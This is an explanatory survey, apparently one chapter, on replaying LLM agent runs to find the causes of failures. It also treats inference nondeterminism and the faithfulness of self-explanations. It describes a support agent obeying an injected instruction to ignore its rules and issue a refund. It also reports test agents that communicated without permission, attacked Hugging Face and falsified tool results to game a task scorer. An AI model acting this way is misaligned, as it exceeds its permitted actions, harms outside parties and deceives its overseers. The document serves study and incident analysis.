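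Hosted language models can return different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding and to the number of requests a server processes together.

Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

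The operations that a language model needs to produce text generally give exactly the same result when their inputs are the same. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, for example, it got exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against a common theory that runs differ because graphics processors do many calculations at once and the order in which these finish might vary.

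The order of addition changes with the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes at once. With a large batch, each processor core can add up all the numbers for one request by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the software picks, and the model then continues from different text.

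The server is still deterministic, because exactly the same set of requests would get the same answers. The other users' requests are an input that varies between runs, and the agent's log does not include them.

According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. When the software added numbers in a fixed order, every run produced the same text. Short answers change less often. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. An agent makes many decisions, so its runs have more opportunities to diverge. If each of 40 decisions had an independent 2.5% chance of changing, 64% of reruns would differ from the original in at least one decision.

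### What exact repetition costs

Fixing the order of addition prevents the server from always using its fastest method. In an early test, a task that normally took 26 seconds took 42, according to the forum discussion of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, then reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

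Other measurements show larger slowdowns. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 requests, only one of which needs an exactly repeatable answer. The whole batch has to use the slower method, which cuts tokens per second by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found reductions of up to 74%.

Both papers propose methods with less overhead. LLM-42 lets the server generate text at full speed, then checks the text of requests that need exact repetition and regenerates any part that fails the check. CoRun pads batches to keep their shape the same, since most fast computation methods give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape.

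Xin and colleagues report a much smaller slowdown for their system, Detent, which keeps the fast methods but fixes the few settings that would otherwise vary with the batch. On two models with 30 billion and 70 billion parameters, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as usual. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

Replaying an agent from the middle of a run creates another difficulty, because the model processes its earlier actions all at once, whereas it originally generated them one token at a time. Xin and colleagues point out that this also changes how the software groups its additions. *Vosti* (2026) varied this and other conditions, and found mismatches in the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang. Its test requires the scores behind every token to match exactly, so a mismatch does not necessarily change the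 text. The two papers still appear to disagree, because Xin and colleagues list both modes as independent of the batch. An investigator would be wise to replay some unchanged steps before relying on either mode.

Exact repetition is mostly limited to people who run the model themselves, because customers of a hosted service do not control how the server groups their requests. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that some current models may not accept a temperature setting. Shah also found that a model running locally repeated exactly when given a fixed seed and one request at a time.

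### Restoring a step and running on

A program can reproduce any recorded run without calling the model by playing back the recorded actions and tool results. This lets a developer stop at any step and inspect the run, but the recording no longer applies once something changes. To answer a counterfactual question, a replay therefore uses the recording up to a chosen step and calls the model after that.

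Shah represents a run as

τ = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*]

Here *s*₀ is the starting state, *a*ₖ is the action at step *k*, *o*ₖ is the result the tool returns, and *y* is the outcome's score, between 0 and 1. The procedure is the same as for running another action forward. The investigator restores the context from before step *k*, changes one thing, such as a tool result, and lets the agent continue.

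Restoring a step requires a record of the exact context the model had before that action, and a transcript of the whole conversation may not be enough. Many agents summarise or drop old messages to save space, so the model may have chosen its thirtieth action without the full third tool result in its context. Restoring the complete transcript would then give the model information it did not have at the time.

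Tools also cause problems because, after the change, the agent may make a request that it never made in the original run, and the recording contains no answer to it. A live tool could answer, but it might also send a second email or issue a second refund. Shah leaves tools with real side effects to others and demonstrates the method on imitation tools with reproducible results.

### Repeating one decision or the whole continuation

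After restoring a step and making a change, an investigator can ask the model for only its next action to see whether the change affects the decision. The investigator can also let the agent finish the task to see whether the change affects the outcome.

In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent failed because of how its program organised the context, for example by burying an important fact under old tool results. They reconstruct the context the model received at a decision, edit it, and draw several next actions from both the original and the edited versions. The draws from the original show how much the decision varies without the edit. Li and colleagues repeat only this decision because rerunning the whole task is expensive and later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

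Their system uses these tests to decide how to improve the way an agent manages its context. On 46 long tasks at a computer terminal, the improved agent scored 44.8%, compared with 41.1% when the system did not use the tests. On new tasks, it scored 43.1% with the tests and 35.3% without them. On the tasks that the system had learned from, the score was slightly higher without the tests. This may be because the tests filtered out changes that suited only the familiar tasks.

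Li and colleagues caution that repeating one decision measures only how sensitive the next action is. A different action may lead to the same result. For example, the delivery robot without R takes the lift and still arrives on time.

In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) study an agent that answers research questions about proteins. When it gets one wrong, other models check the claims in its run against published sources. The researchers then replace one or more false claims with corrected versions, keep everything before the edit fixed, and have the agent redo everything after it. If the new answer is right, they certify the false claims they replaced as the cause of the failure.

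The agent failed on 141 of 346 questions, and corrections repaired 65 of those failures. Correcting a false fact worked in 13 of 36 cases. Corrections worked more often, in 33 of 68 cases, when the agent had found the right evidence but failed to connect it to the answer.

Some of these repairs may have been luck, because the method tries different corrections until one works or its budget runs out. Suppose an agent that continues from the same step with nothing corrected would get a question right 30% of the time. Three reruns would then include at least one right answer 66% of the time, even if the corrections had no effect. To rule out luck, the investigator needs to know how often the agent succeeds without any correction.

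### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, includes rerunning the agent without changing anything. The main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund step does the damage, but it only carries out the decision made in the previous step.

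The method offers five interventions:

| Intervention | What happens at the chosen step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model chooses again from the same context | See whether it decides on a refund again |
| Action | The investigator sets the action | Make it refuse the refund |
| Observation | The investigator replaces the tool's result | Report that the order is past its refund date |
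| Context | The investigator edits the history | Delete the instruction to ignore the rules |
| Policy | Another model takes over from this step | See whether that model also issues the refund |

After each intervention, the agent makes all its later decisions afresh. The method runs the continuation many times, so the result is the proportion of runs with a bad outcome, with a confidence interval.

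Resampling is the baseline because it changes nothing except the draw. For each step in turn, the method keeps the earlier actions as they were, lets the model choose again, and measures how far the proportion of bad outcomes falls below the original run's 100%. The difficulty is that resampling one step also redraws every later step. Suppose that the model decides on a refund in 60% of draws and that the later steps always follow from this decision:

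| Resampling starts at | Bad outcomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 60% | 40 points |
| Deciding on the refund | 60% | 40 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | None |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | None |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision to refund, but only because redrawing the lookup also redraws the later decision. Shah therefore places the cause at the *latest* step whose confidence interval excludes zero. In the example, this is the decision to refund, the last step where redrawing still prevents the failure.

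The step that this rule selects can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose that the model would back out 2% of the time when it is about to issue the refund. With 20 reruns from that step, there is about a two-in-three chance that none would avoid the refund, so the rule would usually select the decision. With 500 reruns, about ten would avoid the refund, so the rule would probably select the step that issues it, even though rerunning from that step rarely helps.

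Resampling also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model obeyed the planted instruction in every draw, no step would show an effect. An agent that repeats exactly never shows an effect under resampling, so an investigator has to change something to learn about it, for example by deleting the instruction from the context.

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the outcome is bad only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong in 30% of draws. In the original run, both went wrong. Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, each mistake is a cause, since avoiding either would have prevented the failure. Resampling from step 1 redraws both steps, so bad outcomes fall from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Resampling from step 2 keeps the first mistake, so bad outcomes fall only to 30%, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing both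 steps lowers the rate of bad outcomes by only 0.91. Shah's rule for locating the cause would select step 2 alone.

To divide responsibility between steps, Shah uses *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games. The method holds some steps at their recorded actions and redraws the others. A step's Shapley value is the average amount that holding it adds to the proportion of bad outcomes, over all the orders in which one could add the steps to the held set. In the example, there are two possibilities for step 1:

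- If step 2 is free, holding step 1 raises bad outcomes from 9% to 30%, which adds 0.21.
- If step 2 is already held, holding step 1 raises them from 30% to 100%, which adds 0.70.

The average is 0.455. Step 2 has the same value by symmetry, and the two add up to 0.91.

Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step process of this kind. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for the third. They summed to 0.909, against an expected 0.91. In a second test, where only one of the three steps was decisive, the rule for locating the cause identified the right step.

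Both tests use synthetic processes that Shah built with a known right answer. They show that the calculations work with three steps and a simple failure rule, but not how well the method would work on a real agent with a long history. A 20-step run has more than a million possible sets of held steps, so the method can only sample them. Some of these sets also produce odd runs. For example, if the method holds the step that issues the refund but redraws the decision, the agent may decide against a refund and issue one anyway.

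Who&When is a public benchmark of failures in systems where several language-model agents work together. The task is to find which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% for identifying the step, achieved by language models that read the transcript and judged it. That result dates from the benchmark's introduction in 2025, so it is a baseline from older models and may not be the best score in 2026. Shah does not report a score for Causal Agent Replay on the benchmark.

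### Reusing the recorded randomness

Resampling shows how often an outcome would follow a change. To find out what would have happened in one particular run, an investigator has to reuse that run's random draws.

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, generate text with the Gumbel-max model, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total. The software creates these random numbers itself, so it can save them and reuse them with an edited prompt.

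Suppose that the next token can only be "ramp" or "lift", and that the saved random numbers are 0.2 for "ramp" and 0.9 for "lift":

| Prompt | Probability of "ramp" | Total for "ramp" | Total for "lift" | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | −0.31 | −0.02 | Lift |
| First edit | 65% | −0.23 | −0.15 | Lift |
| Second edit | 80% | −0.02 | −0.71 | Ramp |

The first edit raises the probability of "ramp" slightly, to 65%, which is not enough to change the token in this run. The token changes once the probability passes about 67%. With fresh random numbers, the first edit would give "ramp" in 65% of runs, which is the correct distribution but does not show what would have happened in this run.

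Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed that the Gumbel-max model described therapy patients, which no record could confirm. A language model's software, however, can actually use the Gumbel-max model to draw tokens. The counterfactual answer is still specific to that software, because another way of drawing tokens could have the same probabilities and give a different text after the same edit.

Reusing random numbers also becomes less meaningful as the two texts diverge. If an edit makes the model insert a word early on, the random numbers saved for the fiftieth token apply to a different place in the sentence. Shah leaves a related method for future work because matching random numbers across diverged contexts is hard.

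The environment has its own randomness, which is usually not recorded. In Farzaneh and colleagues' test, a language-model agent configures a mobile-phone base station at an operator's request. The agent chooses settings such as the number of devices and the traffic load, the network runs, and the agent writes a report. The operator then asks what would have happened with a different request. The method reruns the model on the new request with the saved random numbers. A separate neural network infers the mobile network's conditions from the original run, and a simulator uses them to predict the effects of the new settings.

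Farzaneh and colleagues used a detailed emulator as the real network. They could therefore find the true answer by rerunning the emulator with the edited request and the original seed. These are the average errors over 100 test cases:

| Method | Error in data rate | Error in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Saved random numbers and inferred conditions, in the simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Fresh run on the emulated network | 0.28 | 0.52 |
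| Fresh run in the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The simplified simulator, using conditions inferred from the original run, came closer to the truth than a fresh run on the emulated network. The fresh runs changed both the random numbers and the random network conditions, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the saved random numbers. The agent had to give its settings in a strict format, which may have left little for the token draws to affect.

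The test was also favourable because the simulator used the same underlying software and layout as the emulated network, and the agent configured the network only once in each episode. In a longer run, errors in the inferred conditions could lead the agent to different actions, which would add further errors.

### Deleting a document from the search results

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) used replay to test whether leaving out a document would have mattered. Their agent answers questions from HotpotQA, which often require combining facts from two articles. It can search Wikipedia up to four times and reads up to ten passages after each search. The researchers deleted one passage at a time, kept the earlier part of the run unchanged, and let the agent continue at temperature 0.

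They measured the effect by combining the quality of the final answer, the quality of the next search, and the number of turns the agent needed. They then compared this effect with how useful the passage was by itself, which they measured by giving a model only the passage and the question.

One question is which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. A passage identifies the governor as Linda Lingle but doesn't include her party. The agent can't answer the question from this passage alone, but it can search for her name next.

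Across 23,322 deletions, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.026). Nearly 36% of the passages helped the agent's run without being useful by themselves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn against treating this percentage as a separate finding. About 97% of passages were not useful by themselves and about 37% helped the run, so the overlap would be nearly 36% even if the two measures were unrelated.

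They also looked at how the passages helped. Names that distinguished relevant from irrelevant passages appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. This fits the Lingle example, although they did not test it by changing the names.

Random variation between replays makes the near-zero correlation harder to interpret, because noise in either measure pushes a correlation towards zero and a larger sample does not correct this. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that temperature 0 does not guarantee exact repetition, but expect the variation not to affect their overall conclusions. They report no replays without a deletion, so it is unclear how many of the changes would have happened anyway. On average, deleting a passage made the final answer very slightly better, which suggests that many of the good and bad effects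 cancelled out.

Deleting passages one at a time also has the same weakness as the but-for test. If two passages both name Lingle, deleting either one alone makes no difference.

### When the original and the replay diverge

A single change can alter a run so much that its later steps no longer correspond to those of the original. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues ran into this problem in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites. Their agent, which ran on a small open model, had to choose each action from a list of those available on the page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

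To find out why, they wanted pairs of runs that differed in one respect, with a valid action in one and a nonexistent action in the other. They took runs that began with a valid action, removed that action from the list and ran the agent again. The agent then chose a nonexistent action in only 38% of cases. The runs also diverged quickly:

| Steps after the removal | Same action in both runs | Similarity of the pages |
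|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

The similarity is the number of words that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either, so identical pages score 1.

Some divergence was inevitable, because the removal forced the agent to do something else, which often took it to another page. This divergence is a real effect of the change, but it complicates comparing later steps one by one. If the agent makes a mistake at the third step of only one run, the runs may already differ in the page, the list of actions and the history, and any of these could explain the mistake. Steps with the same number may also involve different parts of the task. If the agent reaches the checkout page at the third step of one run and the fifth step of the other, comparing the two third steps reveals little about how it handles checkouts.

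Aghzal and colleagues wanted to use *activation patching*, which copies a model's internal values from one run into another to see which values affect its choice. This requires closely matched inputs, but after one step the inputs in each pair no longer matched closely enough. The agent used live websites, and the researchers report no reruns with the original list, so changes to the sites could have caused some of the divergence.

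Investigators can still compare the outcomes of runs that have diverged, for example by counting how many reruns complete the task with the action kept and with it removed. They can also compare the decisions at the step where they made the change, before anything else differs.

But even a single decision can have more than one source. Aghzal and colleagues disrupted the model's internal representation of the list of actions at steps where it had made a valid choice. In about half of these steps, the agent had used the same page element earlier in the run. In those steps, its choice usually survived the disruption because the model could copy the element from its record of past actions. Like W and C for the delivery robot, the list and the record could each support the choice alone, so disrupting only the list hid the list's influence.

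## Whether an agent's own account says what would have changed its choice

Asking an agent what would have made it choose differently takes less time and money than replaying its run. Most language-model agents will answer, but the answer's reliability depends on how the agent produces it.

Suppose the delivery robot can explain its choice in two ways. It can use a routine that restores its stored state, deletes assertions, reruns the rule and reports the result, or a language model that reads the trip log and writes an explanation. When the routine deletes W, the rule still selects the ramp. The language model might write, "I took the ramp because the floor was wet. Otherwise I would have taken the corridor." This is plausible but false, because C alone would have kept the robot out of the corridor. The routine can't make this mistake because it reruns the rule, a check the language model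 can skip.

### An account computed by rerunning the decision

Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes a routine of this kind. His system, Debrief, explains the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. After a mission, a user can select a statement from the summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask for the reason. Debrief then works in four steps:

1. It rebuilds the state in which the pilot program made the decision. During the mission, it records each important decision, along with anything in the program's working memory that has changed since the last one.
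2. It disconnects a copy of the decision process from the simulator, runs it in the rebuilt state, and checks that it makes the same decision.
3. It removes items from the state one by one and reruns the decision. If the program now chooses a different action, the removed item mattered. If that item has several parts, Debrief tests each part in the same way.
4. It reports the items that mattered and any action that the program chose instead.

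In Johnson's example, the pilot spots an unknown aircraft on patrol and eventually shoots it down. Debrief needed seven reruns with altered states to explain the decision to use weapons. Two showed that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified which facts about it mattered, such as that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief also reported that in a slightly different situation the pilot would have flown towards the aircraft instead. The user could then ask why the pilot believed that the rules allowed an attack.

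The software behind the pilot does not let a program read its own rules, so Debrief has to find out what matters by experiment, as an outside investigator would. It stores what it learns and therefore needs fewer reruns to explain similar decisions later.

Debrief shares some difficulties with other methods that delete assertions. The pilot program often derives a deleted item again, so Debrief has to detect this. It can also miss that a decision depended on the absence of something, unless the program stores an explicit value such as "unknown". Because it removes items one at a time, it might tell the delivery robot's user about R but not about W or C.

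Johnson showed the explanations to US Naval Reserve fighter pilots and reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the program's behaviour. The pilots often wanted to question the statements in an explanation, which led him to add explanations of beliefs. He gives no scores, so it is hard to judge how much the explanations helped.

### Asking a language model for the smallest change

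A language model writes an explanation like any other text, one token at a time. The explanation may draw on information inside the model about how the model reached its answer, but the model can make a claim without rerunning anything.

A tester can check a model's claim about what would have changed its answer. The tester asks the model for the smallest change to its input that would reverse the answer, makes that change, and gives the altered input to the model in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one. The tester then scores whether the answer reverses and how close the change is to the smallest that would have worked.

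Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered three yes-or-no questions:

- **Income:** does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000?
- **House prices:** does a house with a given floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million?
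- **Heart disease:** does a person of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have heart disease?

Each question had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs, few enough to run every model on all of them. The researchers therefore knew which change was really the smallest in each case, as in the search for a minimal counterfactual state. If *x* is the original input, *x*′ the model's suggestion and *x*\* the nearest input that reverses the answer, then

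*excess distance* = *d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*)

The distance *d* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data. If the nearest successful change is 0.1 away and the model's suggested change is 0.5 away, the excess distance is 0.4.

The researchers first asked for any change that would reverse the answer, and then separately for the smallest. When asked for any change, o3 always suggested one that worked. When asked for the smallest, its suggestions worked only about 40% of the time. The table gives its other results, with excess distances averaged over the suggestions that worked:

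| Question | Excess distance, any change | Excess distance, smallest change | Found the exact smallest, any change | Found the exact smallest, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4% | 26% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 18% |

When o3 had to make a house expensive, in 46% of cases it suggested the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This reverses the answer but shows only that o3 considers the largest possible house expensive. When asked for the smallest change, models usually changed too little. On the income question, the average share of suggestions that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36% across all seven models. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any question.

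Mayne and colleagues tested simpler explanations of these failures. A correct suggestion could fail by chance if a model's answers varied at random, so they asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings. Of its failed suggestions, 91.4% failed in all 50. The distance measure was not the main obstacle either. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was always right, and the two DeepSeek reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time. The other four models scored between 58% and 72%, so difficulty with distances may have contributed to their failures.

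The models may instead have failed to predict their own answers. In 30 of its written reasoning traces, one of the DeepSeek models never checked whether a change would reverse its own decision, and it often described the decision as if some other model had made it. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised the proportion of suggestions that worked only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training does not reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

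All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. The questions were much simpler than most decisions agents make, and Mayne and colleagues expect models that fail with two to four features to struggle when there are more features.

### Predicting the model's answers from its explanation

An explanation can also be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. To test this, researchers give a reader the model's answer to one question and ask the reader to predict its answer to a similar one. The reader may be a person or another language model.

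Chen, Zhong and colleagues formalised this test for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024), but measured only how accurate readers were with the explanation. A reader might have predicted just as well without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the reader *P* predict twice:

- **Without the explanation:** *ŷ*₁ = *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)
- **With the explanation:** *ŷ*₂ = *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

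Here *x* is the original input, *y* the model's answer, *x*′ the altered input and *e* the explanation. The explanation is useful if *ŷ*₂ matches the model's answer to *x*′ more often than *ŷ*₁ does.

The altered input must not be too different from the original. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. A reader then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation could be accurate and still not help, because it doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

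Mayne also led a larger study of this kind, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as readers.

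Their score is the improvement in accuracy as a proportion of the largest improvement possible:

*normalised gain* = (*accuracy with explanation* − *accuracy without*) / (1 − *accuracy without*)

If readers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or 33%.

Explanations helped readers predict the behaviour of all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. The conclusion held when readers saw the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. Hong and Roth ran a similar test with both human and language-model readers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), and Mayne and colleagues describe those results as positive too.

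The normalised gain varied widely by subject. Across all models, it was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

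Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a reader who knew one Qwen model's most likely answer to every question would have a normalised gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so random variation accounted for only about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether models have information about themselves that other models lack. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced a higher normalised gain in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. This is evidence that models have some useful information of this kind, but most of the benefit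 to readers did not depend on it, since the replacements helped almost as much.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Asking for the smallest change tests whether a model can locate the exact point where its answer reverses. A reader can often predict the model's answers without knowing that point. Suppose a model is asked whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and it answers yes if the house has at least 4,000 square feet and no otherwise. For a house of 2,000 square feet, it answers no and explains that the house is too small. A reader can then correctly predict that adding a bathroom won't change the answer. But if the model claims that 3,000 square feet would have been enough, it fails the smallest-change test, because it would still answer no at that size.

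Conversely, a correct account can lead a reader to a wrong prediction. "Without R, I would have taken the lift" correctly states the smallest change that would have altered the delivery robot's choice, at least if all assertions have equal weight. A reader who knew only this might conclude that W and C were irrelevant and predict that the robot would still take the ramp without them, when it would actually take the corridor.

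The results also come from different models, and those in the 2026 study are mostly newer, so some of the contrast may reflect improvements in models between the two studies. Running both tests on the same models would show how much.

For someone investigating a particular decision, the 2026 results are a reason to read the agent's explanation, but not a reason to accept a specific claim about what would have changed the decision. The investigator can check such a claim independently by replaying the decision with that change made.

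### Inferring why agents attacked Hugging Face

Investigators of a real incident may have only what the agents wrote while they worked, and no explanation to test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks when many of them began communicating without permission. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the main motive seemed to be learning how the tasks' automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. Many agents had tasks they could not solve as intended, and they hoped to trick the scorer into passing them.

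The evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. To study motives, the investigators had AI agents classify the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
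| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR warns that it did not have time to inspect these classifications in detail and that the two motives were often hard to separate.

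Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, the written reasoning could have influenced the agent's next action, because it was part of the context from which the model produced that action. However, 97 agents with the same motive are not independent pieces of evidence, because they read each other's messages. The classifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had falsified, although METR found only small, obvious tests of this.

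One agent that coordinated many others asked them to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in their tasks. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is some further evidence for the motive METR inferred, but the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

Even an accurate list of motives would not show which of them made a difference. The two most common motives were shared by 97 and 89 of the 100 agents, so at least 86 must have had both. If either one alone was enough for an agent to join, removing the other would not have changed its choice, as with W and C.

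The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer suggests a more specific counterfactual. They had already found a way to produce passing answers, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in unintended ways. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer made no such check. An agent that knew this could have submitted its answer and might have had no reason to join the attack. The counterfactual should change what the agent's context says about the scorer, because adding the check to the real scorer would not have changed what the agent knew.

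To test this, an investigator could restore an agent's context from just before it joined, correct the statement about the scorer, and let the agent continue several times. For comparison, runs from the same point without the correction would show how often the agent joins when the statement is left as it was. The investigator would also have to reproduce the message board, since the agent's input included other agents' messages.

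METR could not have run this test on the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident. For those agents, the inference about motive therefore rests on the records, not on any rerun by METR. The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but if they had replayed the other agents' contexts with it, Sol might have acted differently from the original model.

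## When a counterfactual question has several answers or none

A replay can answer a counterfactual question only if the question specifies which case to run. "Had the delivery robot not taken the ramp, would it have been on time?" does not, because the robot could have taken either the lift or the corridor. The lift takes 9 minutes, which is within the 10-minute limit, but the corridor takes 12. The question has one answer if it names the foil, which is the alternative to compare with the ramp.

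The weights in the distance measure determine whether the smallest change to the knowledge base leads to the lift or the corridor, so using that change to choose the route would not help.

### Whether one of two opposite answers must be true

Many people feel that the unspecific question must have an answer anyway, since either the robot would have been on time or it would not. Philosophers call the general principle *conditional excluded middle*:

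either (if A, then B) or (if A, then not B)

Conditional excluded middle is the principle that either B would be true if A were true, or B would be false if A were true. Robert Stalnaker defended it and David Lewis rejected it, although both held that a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the closest worlds where the supposition is true. Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one closest world where A is true. B is either true or false in that world, so the principle follows.

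The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* sets out evidence from ordinary speech for conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and B, either B would be true if A were, or B would be false if A were. Someone who denies that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom seems to be telling you that you would die. This evidence is fairly weak, because people also hear other denials as claims that the opposite is true, even when that doesn't follow. "Tom doesn't think it will rain" usually conveys that Tom expects a dry day, though he may have no opinion.

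An argument from probability is harder to dismiss. Suppose nobody ever flips a fair coin. Most people give a 50% probability to "if someone had flipped it, it would have landed heads", and the same to tails. The two claims can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is the sum, 100%. This argument doesn't apply to the robot, because nobody has described a process that would have picked its other route, so there is no 50% to assign.

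Lewis objected that two worlds can tie for closest to ours. He borrowed an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine about two composers, the Frenchman Bizet and the Italian Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither world seems closer to ours, so Lewis counted both claims as false. If the lift and the corridor tie in the same way, then "the robot would have been on time" and "the robot would have been late" are both false. Lewis conceded, as *Talking about worlds* points out, that denying both halves of such a pair sounds like a contradiction.

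The dispute also affects "might". On Lewis's view, "it might have been late" means that it is false that it would have been on time. Anyone who adds conditional excluded middle to this definition gets a strange result:

1. The robot might have been late.
2. So it is false that it would have been on time, by Lewis's definition.
3. So it would have been late, by conditional excluded middle.

"Might" then implies "would", and nobody could say that the robot might have been late and might have been on time. Stalnaker kept his principle and gave up the definition. He took "it might have been late" to mean roughly "for all I know, it would have been late". That reading suits an investigator who has lost the records, but it suits the robot's case less well. Someone who knows the program and every travel time has nothing left to find out, yet can still say that the robot might have been late.

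Stalnaker answered the Bizet and Verdi example by treating closeness as vague. There are several admissible ways to make it precise, and each picks out one closest world. A counterfactual is true if it comes out true on all of them, false if it comes out false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. For the robot, one way of making closeness precise picks the lift and another picks the corridor:

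| Had it not taken the ramp… | Lift closest | Corridor closest | Lewis, with a tie | Stalnaker, with vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it would have been on time | True | False | False | Indeterminate |
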